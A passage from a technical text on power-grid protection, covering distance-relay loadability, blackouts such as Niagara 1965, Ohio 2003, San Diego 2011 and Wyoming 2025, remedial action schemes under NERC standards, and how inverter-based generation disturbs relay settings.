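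At the rated current and full voltage, the relay measures 199,000 volts divided by 2,000 amperes, or about 100 ohms. That is less than 140, but the relay also takes account of the angle by which the current lags the voltage. The lag is about 85 degrees for a short circuit along a high-voltage line and typically 30 degrees or less for load. Many relays use a circular characteristic called a mho circle, whose reach shrinks as the angle moves away from the line's own:

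reach at angle θ = setting × cos(85° − θ)

At 30 degrees, the 140-ohm setting reaches only 80 ohms, so the relay does not trip under normal load. Then a neighbouring line trips. The current rises to 2,600 amperes, the voltage falls to 90 percent, and the relay measures 69 ohms. Because this is below 80 ohms, the relay trips after its delay of a second or two, as it would for a fault.

When voltages are low, lines often carry more reactive power, which sustains magnetic and electric fields but delivers no net energy. This also makes the current lag further behind the voltage. At a lag of 45 degrees, the same setting reaches 107 ohms, and the relay would trip at the line's rated current and full voltage.

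A somewhat longer delay wouldn't solve the problem, because an overload can last for many minutes. Relays that detect faults to ground are less likely to mistake load for a fault, since those faults usually unbalance the three wires and ordinary load doesn't. A distant short circuit across all three wires is the hardest fault to distinguish from load, because it is just as balanced.

### The relay at Niagara in 1965

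At 5:16:11 p.m. on 9 November 1965, a backup relay at the Sir Adam Beck No. 2 hydroelectric plant in Ontario opened one of five 230-kilovolt lines carrying power from Niagara towards Toronto. The Federal Power Commission (1965) found that the relay was set to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below what the line could carry. The flow had averaged 356 megawatts, and a normal fluctuation raised it to that level.

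Ontario Hydro, the plant's owner, had a good reason for the low setting. In 1956 a breaker had failed to open during a fault on one of these lines. The plant lost all its generation, and parts of Ontario and New York lost power. In January 1963 the company changed the backup relays so that they would also clear a fault if a breaker stuck at Beck or at the next switching station, in Burlington. To detect faults that far away, the relays had to be set to trip well below the lines' capacity.

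Loads in 1963 were much lower than 375 megawatts, so the setting did no harm. By late 1965, outages at another plant had increased Ontario's imports from the United States, and winter demand was rising. Ontario Hydro told investigators that its operators did not know about the setting, so they could not have kept the flow below it.

The five lines had been carrying roughly 1,500 megawatts towards Toronto. When one tripped, the other four had to carry an average of 375 megawatts each. The Federal Power Commission found that all four were then loaded above their relays' settings, and they tripped one after another in less than three seconds. Because the relays had similar settings, one false trip led to the loss of the whole route, which nobody had planned for at Niagara.

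The 1,500 megawatts then reversed direction and surged into New York State. Within four seconds of the first trip, the region had split into four isolated sections, apart from an area in Maine and New Hampshire that kept its supply. New York City's utility kept operating with difficulty until 5:28 p.m. while its generators made up for shortages elsewhere. The blackout covered 80,000 square miles and directly affected an estimated 30 million people.

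Two lines across the Niagara River stayed connected during the first surge because their overload relays had a higher setting, 864 megawatts, and a time delay longer than the surge.

### Sammis–Star and thirteen more lines in 2003

Starting at 15:05 on 14 August 2003, three 345-kilovolt lines in northern Ohio sagged into trees and tripped. These were real faults, and clearing them was correct, but each trip pushed more power onto the remaining lines. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 distance relay tripped the Sammis–Star line. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) found no fault on the grid at that moment and no major power swing. The relay operated as designed, with current above the line's emergency rating, low voltage, and reactive power flow almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day.

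Sammis–Star was the last 345-kilovolt route from southeast Ohio into the north of the state. For the next three minutes, the grid settled after each further loss. At 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, two more 345-kilovolt lines tripped. Zone 3 distance relays operated on both, although the first line also had a fault to ground. The flow from Michigan into northern Ohio jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts.

Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6, thirteen important lines tripped this way. Some of the relays were in Michigan, where owners had set distance zone 2 to act as distance zone 3, reaching more than 200 percent past the line with no deliberate delay. Large power swings followed, which relays also registered as faults. By 16:13, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. The blackout affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 megawatts of demand.

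The Task Force concluded that these relays did not cause the blackout but "greatly expanded and accelerated" its spread. It reasoned that the overloaded lines might have taken 20 to 30 minutes to heat up and sag until they touched something. One smaller line in Ohio lasted 20 minutes at 160 to 180 percent of its normal rating. If the other lines had stayed connected for even 15 minutes, operators might have recognised the problem and disconnected some customers to reduce the overload.

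The relays took away time that operators could have used to disconnect customers, but there is little reason to think that operators at FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility, would have done so. Their control room alarms had stopped working at 14:14, and the company made no attempt to disconnect customers in the hour before the Sammis–Star line tripped. It also had no automatic scheme for disconnecting them.

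Some trips also helped by separating the unstable part of the grid from areas that still had enough generation, and most of New England kept its supply. A rule against lines tripping without a fault would have removed this protection as well.

### The same line twice in India

India's grid failed on two consecutive days in July 2012. Several lines between the western and northern regions were out of service, and the north was drawing heavily on the rest. At about 02:33 on 30 July, zone 3 distance protection tripped a 400-kilovolt line from Bina to Gwalior. India's official enquiry committee found no electrical fault and attributed the trip to high current and low voltage. The northern region separated from the west and collapsed, cutting off about 36,000 megawatts of demand.

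At about 13:00 the next day, the Bina–Gwalior line tripped again without a fault. This time the northern, eastern and north-eastern regions collapsed, and about 48,000 megawatts of load lost supply. Restoring power had not removed the conditions that led to the first trip. The committee also blamed weakened interregional links and states that drew more power than they had scheduled, so a different relay setting would not have solved the whole problem.

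### A limit on relay reach

North America responded to the 2003 blackout with a standard on relay loadability, the load a line can carry before its relays trip it. NERC's board approved the first version on 12 February 2008, and federal regulators approved the standard in 2010.

NERC's *PRC-023-1* offers thirteen criteria for setting relays that detect faults between wires. Under the first, a relay must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating for the duration nearest four hours. Another sets this limit at 115 percent of a 15-minute rating, if the owner has one. In either case, the engineer checks the setting at 85 percent voltage and an angle of 30 degrees.

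For the 2,000-ampere line, the first criterion gives:

Z = 0.85 × 345,000 / (√3 × 1.5 × 2,000) = 56.4 ohms

The division by √3 converts the voltage between two wires into the voltage from one wire to ground. The relay's reach at 30 degrees must stay below 56.4 ohms. For a mho circle with an 85-degree angle, the setting itself can therefore be at most:

56.4 / cos(85° − 30°) = 98 ohms

The table compares the original 140-ohm setting with one of 98 ohms.

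| Condition | What the relay measures | Set to 140 ohms | Set to 98 ohms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load at 2,000 A, full voltage | 100 ohms at 30° | No trip | No trip |
| Overload at 2,600 A, 90% voltage | 69 ohms at 30° | Trips | No trip |
| The standard's test, 3,000 A, 85% voltage | 56.4 ohms at 30° | Trips | No trip |
| Fault at the end of the next line | 130 ohms at 85° | Trips | No trip |

The last row shows the drawback of the limit. With infeed, a 98-ohm setting covers only about 19 of the next line's 30 ohms. If a breaker sticks during a fault near the far end of that line, this relay won't detect the fault until other sources have disconnected.

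The standard's test doesn't cover every overload either. If reactive power increases the angle to 45 degrees, the 98-ohm setting reaches 75 ohms. At 85 percent voltage the relay would then trip at about 2,250 amperes, only 12 percent above the line's rating.

The limit also depends on an accurate rating. In 2003 FirstEnergy used an emergency rating of 1,310 megavolt-amperes for Sammis–Star, while a neighbouring utility and two regional coordinators used 1,076. Applying the 150 percent criterion to these ratings would have limited the mho setting to about 90 ohms on FirstEnergy's figure and 109 ohms on the others'. A relay set to 109 ohms would break the rule if the higher rating were correct.

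On some long lines, relays can't meet the main criteria and still detect every fault on the line. The standard then allows the owner to calculate a lower capability and use it as the line's rating, if the planners and operators responsible for the area agree. In 1965, operators at Niagara did not know the limit that the relays placed on their lines.

### Whether to keep distance zone 3

By 2004 many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using distance zone 3 on lines of 230 kilovolts and above, according to the Task Force. They had some reason to, because duplicate relays and breaker-failure protection in modern substations clear most faults locally. Zone 3 waits one to two seconds before tripping, which is often too slow to keep nearby generators in step, and it can falsely trip a healthy line whenever the grid is under strain.

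The reason to keep remote backup protection is that local devices can fail together, as they did at Westwing. A relay at another station, with its own battery and wiring, may then be the only one that can clear the fault. Ontario Hydro wanted this protection because of the 1956 failure at Beck, but the setting it chose caused a larger blackout nine years later.

Engineers can also change the shape of the relay's reach. Load-encroachment logic blocks tripping at the impedances and angles that normal and emergency load can produce. In the example, the relay could keep its 140-ohm setting and trip for the distant fault at 85 degrees without tripping for the overload at 30 degrees. The blocked area has to be wide enough to cover load with a lot of reactive power, but if it is too wide, the relay may miss a fault through an arc or other resistance, which has a smaller angle than a solid short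 circuit.

Removing distance zone 3 is sensible where local protection is fully independent, including its battery, and someone has tested it. Elsewhere, a remote relay that passes the loadability test is worth keeping, because without it a fault may not be cleared. In both cases, operators still need to plan for the power that shifts to other lines when a line trips.

### Hidden failures

The relays at Niagara and Sammis–Star operated according to their settings. In the 1990s, the American power engineers Arun Phadke and James Thorp drew attention to a different problem, which they called hidden failures. A hidden failure is a lasting defect that has no effect in normal operation but makes a relay disconnect healthy equipment when another event occurs on the grid, such as a nearby fault.

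For example, the timer contact in a zone 3 distance relay can stick closed. While the measured impedance is high, the relay does nothing and appears healthy. When a fault occurs on the next line, the relay trips at once instead of giving that line's own relays time to clear it. The defect matters only for faults within the relay's reach, so a longer reach means more faults can trigger a wrong trip. In a blocking scheme, a dead communications channel can have a similar effect.

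Because of these failures, engineers who treat each line loss as a separate accident will underestimate the chance of losing several lines. Suppose a fault tests ten nearby relays, each with a 1 percent chance of having such a defect. If the defects are independent, the chance that at least one healthy line trips with the faulted one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6 percent. A design flaw or wrong setting shared by several relays would make multiple false trips even more likely.

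Routine maintenance finds some of these defects, but only if the test reproduces the conditions that expose them. A technician who checks only that the relay trips for a fault on its own line won't find the stuck timer. The test must also simulate a fault beyond the line and confirm that the relay waits. Modern relays monitor much of their own hardware, but this monitoring can't detect whether an engineer entered the right setting.

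### What misoperation rates measure

NERC tracks relay errors through the misoperation rate, the number of misoperations divided by all protection system operations. Recent rates from three of its regional organisations range from about 4 to 7 percent. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* counts 53 misoperations among 1,223 operations on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* puts the rate for MRO, in central North America, at nearly 6 percent in 2024, its lowest in six years, and projects a similar rate for 2025.

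ReliabilityFirst's *2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* reports 133 misoperations among 1,843 operations (7.2 percent) in its part of the eastern grid. The rate was above 11 percent from 2016 to 2019.

The leading causes of misoperations differ by region. In ReliabilityFirst's region, failed relays were the most common cause in 2024, with 29 cases, ahead of incorrect settings. Incorrect settings caused a much larger share of misoperations on the western grid. New hardware would address much of the problem of failed relays but could worsen the problem of incorrect settings.

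*NERC MISOPS*, a study from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, reports that unnecessary trips are by far the largest category of misoperation in NERC's data and that most misoperations involve line protection. It also repeats NERC's view that misoperations have made most cascading blackouts worse. The large share of unnecessary trips fits the old preference for dependability.

A falling misoperation rate is encouraging but is a poor guide to the risk of a large blackout. A year with more lightning produces more correct trips, which lowers the rate even if the number of errors stays the same. The rate also counts a false trip on a lightly loaded line the same as one that splits a grid. A trip like the one at Sammis–Star might not count as an error if the owner judged that the relay had operated as intended.

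NERC (2026) plans an annual in-depth analysis of individual misoperations for protection engineers, rather than another metric. A working group expects to publish the first one by the end of 2026.

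## Designing schemes that act across many zones

Even after relays clear a fault correctly, the rest of the grid may be overloaded or unstable. In the earlier example, the loss of one of three lines left the other two carrying 900 megawatts each, above their continuous limit of 800. Overheating takes minutes, so operators might have time to reduce the flow by hand. They would not have time if the two lines were too weak to hold up the voltage or keep distant generators synchronized, because either failure can develop within a second.

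Limiting the total flow to 1,600 megawatts avoids the risk, but it leaves a third of the three lines' combined capacity unused almost all the time. A fourth line would be expensive. It is cheaper to install an automatic scheme that disconnects generators at the sending end as soon as a line trips. If the flow is 1,800 megawatts, disconnecting 200 megawatts of generation brings the two remaining lines back to 800 each.

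Such a scheme disconnects generators that have no fault and may be far from the faulted line. A protection zone can't limit this kind of authority, so engineers limit it by listing in advance the conditions the scheme responds to and the actions it may take.

### What NERC counts as a remedial action scheme

NERC calls this a remedial action scheme. Its definition covers any scheme that detects predetermined conditions on the grid and automatically corrects them, for example by tripping generators, disconnecting customers or reconfiguring the network. The aim may be to keep the grid stable, hold voltages and flows within limits, or contain a cascade of failures.

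That wording could cover a great deal of ordinary equipment, so the definition has fourteen exclusions. Henneberg and Erwin explain in *NERC Standard PRC-012-2 Remedial Action Schemes* that the exclusions keep commonly used protection and controls from falling under the rules unintentionally. NERC excludes ordinary fault protection, automatic reclosing and a generator's own speed and voltage controls. It also excludes the separate relays that disconnect customers when the frequency falls, which have their own standard.

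The engineering society IEEE uses a broader term, "system integrity protection scheme", which does include those load-shedding relays. NERC's drafters decided against it because regions already used "special protection system" and "remedial action scheme" inconsistently, several had their own definitions, and a new term would have added to the confusion. Henneberg and Erwin count 552 remedial action schemes in North America, 282 of them on the western grid as of April 2016.

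### One scheme from arming to tripping

Suppose the station at the sending end of the three lines has twelve generators producing 150 megawatts each. A controller continuously adds up the flows on the lines. Below 1,600 megawatts the scheme stays disarmed, so the loss of a line triggers no further action. Above that level the controller arms the scheme and selects enough generators to cover the excess. At 1,800 megawatts the excess is 200, so it selects two generators.

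If the breaker on one of the two generators sticks, only 150 megawatts are disconnected and each remaining line carries 825 megawatts. The engineer can set the controller to trip three generators instead, so that disconnecting any two is enough. Henneberg and Erwin list this method, called overarming, among the ways to tolerate the failure of a single component. But when all three breakers work, the grid loses 450 megawatts of generation, and other power stations must have enough in reserve to replace it.

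Lightning then strikes one line. The controller must confirm that the line is out of service, because acting on a false signal would trip healthy generators. In this design, it waits for a signal that a breaker has opened and checks that the current has stopped. The times below are examples for a fast scheme on a 60-hertz grid.

| Step | Time in cycles | Total elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| The line's relays detect the fault and order a trip | 1 | 1 |
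| The line's breakers interrupt the current | 2 | 3 |
| The controller confirms that the line is out | 2 | 5 |
| The trip signal reaches the power station | 1 | 6 |
| The generators' breakers open | 2 | 8 |

Eight cycles is 133 milliseconds. A scheme that only prevents overheating could take several seconds and use the extra time to check its inputs, but one that prevents a loss of stability or a voltage collapse can't wait that long. In an area that imports power, a similar scheme would disconnect customers instead of generators.

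### Disconnecting customers as the frequency falls

A remedial action scheme responds only to conditions that its designers listed. Underfrequency load shedding covers a much wider range of events, because frequency falls whenever demand exceeds generation, whatever the reason. Each relay measures the frequency at its own substation and disconnects local customers when it drops below a set level. The frequency is nearly the same across a connected grid, so relays hundreds of kilometres apart can act in a fixed order without exchanging signals.

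European Union rules for the continental grid, which normally runs at 50 hertz, require relays to disconnect 5 percent of demand as a first step when the frequency falls to 49 hertz. By 48 hertz, the relays must have disconnected about 45 percent in total, in at least six steps of no more than 10 percent each. The table shows a hypothetical sequence that fits those rules, on a grid with 10,000 megawatts of demand that suddenly loses 2,000 megawatts of generation.

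| Frequency | Demand disconnected at this step | Running total | Shortage remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49.0 Hz | 5% | 5% | 1,500 MW |
| 48.8 Hz | 8% | 13% | 700 MW |
| 48.6 Hz | 8% | 21% | None, with 100 MW to spare |
| 48.4 Hz | 8% | 29% | Step not reached |
| 48.2 Hz | 8% | 37% | Step not reached |
| 48.0 Hz | 8% | 45% | Step not reached |

If the spinning machines store the equivalent of four seconds of the grid's full demand, the frequency falls at this rate, in hertz per second:

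50 × shortage / (2 × 4 × 10,000)

With a shortage of 2,000 megawatts, the frequency falls by 1.25 hertz per second and reaches 49 hertz in 0.8 seconds. Each step takes another 0.15 seconds to open its breakers, while the frequency keeps falling. The third step stops the fall at about 48.5 hertz, 1.4 seconds after the generation was lost. In practice the fall would usually stop sooner, because other generators increase their output and motors draw less power at a lower frequency.

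Dividing the disconnections into steps keeps the relays from disconnecting far too much. Disconnecting 45 percent of demand all at once at 49 hertz would remove 4,500 megawatts to cover a shortage of 2,000, and the frequency would then rise dangerously. But the steps together disconnect at most 45 percent of demand, which isn't enough if part of a grid becomes isolated with only half the generation it needs.

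Relays that automatically shed load when frequency drops operated in Britain in 2019 and in Spain and Portugal in 2025. Similar relays can respond to low voltage instead.

### How two schemes interacted in 2011

On the afternoon of 8 September 2011, an 11-minute disturbance cut off power to about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico's Baja California, according to the *FERC/NERC Staff Report on the September 8, 2011 Blackout* (2012). It began when a single 500-kilovolt line faulted and tripped during maintenance work (Mirheydar, *September 8, 2011 Pacific Southwest Blackout Causes and Recommendations*, 2012). The power the line had carried towards San Diego moved to lower-voltage networks and to Path 44, a group of 230-kilovolt lines that enters the San Diego area from the north at the San Onofre nuclear plant.

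A separation scheme at San Onofre was set to disconnect Path 44 if its current passed 8,000 amperes. As transformers and a generator tripped farther east, the current rose to 7,800 amperes. At 230 kilovolts, the remaining 200 amperes amount to only about 80 megawatts.

At 15:37:55 another line tripped in the Imperial Irrigation District, east of San Diego. The southern part of the district's network could now draw power only from San Diego's utility, over the S Line. The S Line's own remedial action scheme then tripped generators at Imperial Valley. Those generators had also been helping to supply San Diego, so more power had to come in over Path 44. The scheme then opened the S Line itself, separating the district from San Diego.

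Opening the S Line should have eased the load on Path 44 somewhat, but the generators were already disconnected. The current on Path 44 had passed 8,000 amperes and peaked at 9,500. At 15:38:21, 26 seconds after the line tripped in the district, the San Onofre scheme separated San Diego, Yuma and the Mexican utility's network in Baja California from the rest of the western grid.

The new island had far too little generation. Underfrequency relays disconnected customers, but the frequency kept falling and the island collapsed. Both reactors at San Onofre also shut down. NERC's *September 2011 Southwest Blackout Event* reports that nearly 1.5 million customers in the San Diego area lost power, some for up to 12 hours. Water and sewage pumping stations lost power too, and sewage spills closed beaches.

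The S Line scheme acted on an overload of the S Line, and the San Onofre scheme acted on an overload of Path 44. Each responded to the condition its designers had chosen, but the S Line scheme made the overload on Path 44 worse. An engineer who studied either scheme alone could have missed this. The study has to include both schemes and start from a grid that has already lost other equipment, since Path 44 had plenty of margin on an ordinary day.

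### Approving and reviewing a scheme

Remedial action schemes get a heavier review than ordinary relay settings under NERC standard PRC-012-2, *Remedial Action Schemes*, which FERC approved in September 2017. Earlier standards left each regional body to write its own review process. According to Henneberg and Erwin, FERC considered those standards too incomplete to enforce and saw a conflict of interest in giving the job to the bodies that also audit utilities.

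Before a new scheme goes into service, its owner must get approval from the reliability coordinator, an organisation that oversees the grid across several utilities. The owner submits drawings, the conditions the scheme monitors, the actions it takes and any studies showing that those actions work. The coordinator normally has four months to review them, and the owner must resolve every reliability problem it identifies. The same process applies to significantly changing or retiring a scheme.

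The standard relaxes some requirements for a "limited impact" scheme. To qualify, a scheme must be unable to cause or contribute to cascading failures, instability or voltage collapse, whether it operates by mistake or fails to operate.

| Requirement | Most schemes | Limited-impact schemes |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by the reliability coordinator | Yes | Yes |
| If one faulty component causes a false operation | The grid must stay stable and within its limits, without cascading | Only the general limited-impact test applies |
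| If one component fails when the scheme is needed | The grid must still meet the performance required for that event | Only the general limited-impact test applies |
| Re-evaluation by planners | At least every 5 years | At least every 5 years |
| Functional test | At least every 6 years | At least every 12 years |
| Analysis after each operation or failure to operate | Within 120 days | Within 120 days |

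The three-line scheme has a weakness under the single-component rule. Overarming covers a stuck generator breaker, but if the only controller fails, no generator trips and the remaining lines stay overloaded. Unless the scheme qualifies as limited impact, the owner needs a second controller or some other backup. As with relays, a second controller makes false trips more likely. Henneberg and Erwin suggest voting among three controllers where a false operation would matter more.

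Every five years, planners check that the scheme still corrects the conditions it was designed for and doesn't interact badly with other schemes or protection systems, the kind of problem that appeared in 2011. After each operation, the owner checks that the right conditions triggered the scheme and that it responded as designed, solved the problem and had no harmful side effects. If the owner finds a deficiency, it must report it and prepare a corrective plan within six months.

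This analysis can miss a scheme's failure to arm. Henneberg and Erwin note that a scheme that fails to arm counts as having failed to operate only if the grid also needed it to act. A mistake in arming may therefore go uninvestigated until a line trips and the scheme doesn't act.

### A disarmed scheme in Wyoming

On 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp opened a healthy 500-kilovolt line in Wyoming for planned work, and within six seconds more than 250,000 customers lost power. The utility had disarmed the scheme that might have prevented the outage, according to WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026).

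The line, from Aeolus to Clover, and a second 500-kilovolt line, from Aeolus to Anticline, carried large amounts of wind and thermal power out of the region. PacifiCorp had a remedial action scheme that tripped wind generation if either line was lost. The utility didn't want the scheme to operate during planned switching, because staff would then have to reset the generators' lockouts by hand at the station. So its operators raised the arming setpoint above the actual flow, as the utility's manual allowed.

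As a substitute for the scheme, PacifiCorp's procedure used a computer program that simulated the loss of each important line with the scheme disarmed. If the program showed a problem, operators would reduce wind generation before switching. That day they saw no problem. The program had calculated a voltage of 450 kilovolts at Aeolus, which should have triggered an alarm, but nobody had enabled the alarm for those busbars since they were commissioned in 2020. The program also had missing or wrong limits for 43 percent of the generators it modelled, so it overestimated the reactive power they could supply, and the real voltage fell much further than it had calculated.

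Two reliability coordinators share the region, and neither knew that the scheme was disarmed. RC West's simulations showed low voltages, and its staff noticed that the simulated scheme wasn't tripping any generation. But the only sign of the scheme's status was a small box on a display that changed from solid to empty, with no alarm, and PacifiCorp hadn't called. The staff also doubted their program because it had left about 64 cases unsolved in the previous two months. The other coordinator, SPP, couldn't see the scheme's status and assumed it was available, so its simulations showed no problem.

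RC West still expected PacifiCorp to reduce wind generation before opening the line, but PacifiCorp understood from an earlier conversation that it no longer had to. The work was running more than four hours late, and forecasts had put wind generation over 1,000 megawatts higher at noon than at 8 a.m., the original time.

After the breaker at Aeolus opened, the voltage there fell to 28 percent of normal in 344 milliseconds. The Aeolus–Anticline line then tripped in distance zone 1, as it would for a nearby fault. Thirteen more lines had tripped by 623 milliseconds, and WECC and NERC judge all of these trips correct. A scheme with the eight-cycle budget above would have disconnected generators in 133 milliseconds. SPP's simulations, which assumed an armed scheme, also suggest that tripping wind generation could have kept the grid secure.

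The lost lines left an island with about 4,500 megawatts of generation and only 1,000 of demand. The frequency rose as high as 62.76 hertz, and generators tripped. Underfrequency relays then disconnected about 212 megawatts of demand before the island collapsed. This load shedding later complicated the recovery. When PacifiCorp re-energised a neighbour's network without warning, the network had so little demand that its voltage rose too high.

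PRC-012-2 doesn't list a temporary change to an arming setpoint among the changes that need new approval. A coordinator can therefore approve a scheme and later not know whether it is switched on. PacifiCorp plans to review its schemes so that they no longer rely on operators raising the arming limits by hand, and RC West plans to treat certain changes in a scheme's status as top-priority alarms.

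### A scheme built for power flowing south

A scheme can also be armed and working but no longer suit the grid. A large scheme called WECC-1 can split the western grid into a northern and a southern part. Chris Sanford is a dispatcher at the Bonneville Power Administration (BPA), a federal agency that operates much of the transmission network in the Pacific Northwest. At a workshop in August 2026, he said he was worried that WECC-1 "does not consider south-to-north flows" (DiGangi, 2026, *The Western energy market must shift as power flows evolve, say experts*).

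Hutchins and Zornes (2024), in *South to North Flows In the WECC*, compared planning cases with public records and found that power had flowed north from California to the Northwest during recent cold spells. Planners had long assumed that it would flow south, even in winter, and one case for the winter of 2024–25 had 4,400 megawatts scheduled in that direction. On 13 January 2024, when demand in the Northwest reached 31,689 megawatts, the two main connections with California carried 3,561 megawatts north.

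The Northwest had closed about 2,660 megawatts of coal-fired and other thermal plants and added at least 2,000 megawatts of large new loads. Hutchins and Zornes estimate that these and other changes reduced the power the region could export by about 4,800 megawatts in five years. Northward flow is now routine too. BPA (2026) lists the alternating-current connection's northward rating as 3,100 megawatts and describes all of it as subscribed.

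The direction of flow determines which side has too much power after a separation. If 3,000 megawatts are flowing south when the connection trips, the north has 3,000 megawatts too many, so a scheme should trip generators there. If the power is flowing north, the north is left 3,000 megawatts short, and tripping its generators would make the shortage worse. A scheme that arms only for southward flow would do nothing in that case, and underfrequency relays would have to disconnect customers. Sanford's warning is one dispatcher's judgement, and it doesn't establish whether WECC-1 would trip the northern generators or do nothing.

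A five-year evaluation won't necessarily reveal such a gap. Planners must check that a scheme corrects the conditions it was designed for, and a scheme designed for southward flow could pass that check every time. To find the gap, they would also have to simulate the grid with power flowing north. Hutchins and Zornes wrote in 2024 that WECC did not study such winters. They proposed planning cases with 1,500 megawatts flowing north on the alternating-current connection within two years and 2,500 megawatts within ten.

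## Revising relay settings as inverter-based generation grows

WECC-1's designers assumed that power would flow south, and engineers make similar assumptions when setting ordinary relays. On a feeder, they have usually assumed that fault current comes from the substation and is several times larger than load current. On transmission lines, they have also relied on the pattern of current that a rotating generator produces during a fault. Solar, wind and battery plants can make all of these assumptions false.

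Such plants are called inverter-based resources because they connect through inverters, electronic devices that turn direct current into alternating current. An inverter's controls limit its current because a large current quickly overheats its transistors. Slane and Mate (2026) write in *Impact of Inverter-Based Resources on the Protection of the Electrical Grid* that a conventional synchronous generator supplies at least five times its rated current during a fault, while an inverter supplies at most twice its rated current. Before the controls act, an inverter's current can spike to about five times its rated value for a few milliseconds. Slane and Mate warn that these spikes could trip some relays too early on a grid with many inverters.

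Most inverters are grid-following, which means they measure the grid's voltage and inject a controlled current in step with it. Grid-forming inverters produce their own voltage and can keep supplying customers when the grid is unavailable.

### A second source on the feeder

The 11-kilovolt feeder in the earlier calculation had relays at A, B and C with pickups of 500, 300 and 200 amperes. All its fault current came from the substation at A. If 2 megavolt-amperes (MVA) of inverters connect at B, their rated current is 2,000,000 / (√3 × 11,000), or 105 amperes. If their output is limited to 1.2 times that current, they can add at most 126 amperes to a fault.

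This can keep an upstream relay from detecting a fault, a problem called blinding. For example, a fault at the end of a long side branch between B and C used to draw 600 amperes through A. The inverters' current raises the voltage at B, so less current flows from the substation. About four-fifths of the impedance lies beyond B, so the current at A falls by four-fifths of the inverters' 126 amperes, to 499. Relay A would previously have tripped after about 6.7 seconds if B had failed, but now it never starts timing. Relay B measures 625 amperes and still trips, but A no longer backs it up for this fault.

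The opposite error is sympathetic tripping, in which a healthy feeder trips for a fault on a neighbouring feeder. A 2 MVA rotating generator just beyond C would send about 450 amperes backwards through C, B and A towards a fault on the next feeder. Relay C would trip in about 0.42 seconds, while a relay on the faulted feeder with A's settings would take 0.52 seconds. Inverters with the same total rating would supply only 126 amperes, and they would need to total more than about 3.2 MVA to exceed C's pickup. Directional relays prevent this kind of trip.

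New generation can also upset the coordination between fuses and reclosers, which are breakers that open and close again automatically. Many utilities set a recloser to open before the fuse on a side branch melts, so that a brief fault doesn't leave customers without power until a crew replaces the fuse. For example, a recloser might open in 0.10 seconds at 1,000 amperes and the fuse melt in 0.12. If inverters beyond the recloser add 126 amperes, the fuse carries 1,126 and melts in about 0.095 seconds, before the recloser opens, because its heating grows with the square of the current. Even if the recloser opens first, the inverters may keep feeding the arc during the pause meant to extinguish it.

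### An island with too little fault current

When the breaker at A opens, local generation may keep the feeder energized as an island. Grid-forming inverters can do this by design. Grid-following inverters normally need a grid voltage to follow, but several of them may sustain an island briefly by accident if local demand nearly matches their output. Repair crews may then find a live line that they expected to be dead, and a recloser may reconnect the island when its voltage is not synchronized with the grid's.

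The island also has very little fault current. A short circuit just beyond C used to draw 2,000 amperes. If the 2 MVA of inverters at B are the only source, it draws 126 amperes. Relay C does not operate because its pickup is 200 amperes, and relays A and B do not operate either.

Lowering C's pickup barely helps. The island's load can reach 105 amperes, so a relay that resets at 95 percent of pickup needs a pickup of at least 111 amperes. At that setting and with its existing time multiplier, C would take about 2.8 seconds to trip for 126 amperes. Extra inverter capacity would raise the possible load along with the fault current, so the ratio of fault current to load would stay just as low.

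Low voltage is a clearer sign of a short circuit, but it indicates little about the fault's location. The section between B and C has an impedance of about 1.06 ohms, so 126 amperes produce a difference of only 133 volts between its ends, about 2 percent of normal voltage. Relays at B and C would both detect the fault and would need fixed delays or a signal to determine which trips first. The inverters may also disconnect before either relay acts.

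### How an inverter changes the direction of a fault

Transmission relays depend less on the size of the current and more on its pattern. Engineers can describe any three unbalanced currents as the sum of three simpler sets. The positive-sequence set is balanced and follows the normal order of the three wires. The negative-sequence set is also balanced but follows the reverse order. The zero-sequence currents rise and fall together in all three wires. A healthy line carries almost entirely positive-sequence current, so a substantial negative-sequence current is a good sign of an unbalanced fault.

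A rotating generator responds to negative-sequence current much like a coil. The ratio of negative-sequence voltage to current at the relay therefore has an angle near −90 degrees for a fault ahead of the relay and near 90 degrees for one behind it. A directional element uses that difference to block trips for faults behind the relay. Other elements compare the angles of the sequence currents to identify which wires are faulted.

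Software determines how an inverter responds to a fault. *Advanced Reactance Method* (Loebel, Polster and Jaeger, 2026) describes two common designs of grid-following inverter. Older ones hold negative-sequence current at zero, so a directional element that relies on that current has nothing to measure. Newer ones inject negative-sequence current to imitate a coil, but only until they reach their current limit.

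Li, Wu and Wang (2025), in *Impact of Grid-Forming Inverters on Protective Relays*, examined the effect of the limit on current in grid-forming inverters. Some controls cap the current directly. Others use a virtual impedance, lowering the inverter's voltage as if a resistor or coil were connected in series. They simulated a 100-megawatt plant on a 100-kilometre, 220-kilovolt line, with a short circuit from two wires to ground at the midpoint.

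When the inverter's virtual impedance was mostly resistive, with a reactance one tenth of its resistance, two of the relay's elements failed. The directional element's angle was −152.1 degrees, outside the range the relay accepts for a fault ahead. The angle used to identify the faulted wires was −51.7 degrees, but the relay accepts only angles within 30 degrees of zero for this fault. When the reactance was 20 times the resistance, the angles were −92.3 and −5.5 degrees, and both elements worked. Tests that ran the inverter's controls, the grid model and the relay logic on three separate real-time units showed the same pattern. A common type of limiter that caps the current directly also made both elements fail.

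Zero-sequence measurements stayed reliable because they depended on the plant's transformer rather than the inverter's controls. They don't help with a short circuit between two wires that has no connection to the ground, because it produces no zero-sequence current. Current in a parallel line can also distort the measurements.

### Why a distance relay misplaces the fault

A distance relay near an inverter has a further problem when the fault has some resistance, for example from an arc. The relay measures only its own current, but current from the far end also flows through that resistance. In simplified form:

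measured impedance = line impedance to the fault + fault resistance × (local current + remote current) / local current

In the earlier example, the relay at station P reaches 8 ohms in distance zone 1 and 12 ohms in distance zone 2, on a 10-ohm line to Q. Suppose an inverter plant behind P supplies 500 amperes to a fault at Q's busbar, other lines at Q supply 5,000 amperes, and the arc has a resistance of half an ohm. If the two currents are in phase, the arc adds only resistance to the impedance the relay measures, so the measured reactance is still 10 ohms and gives the right distance.

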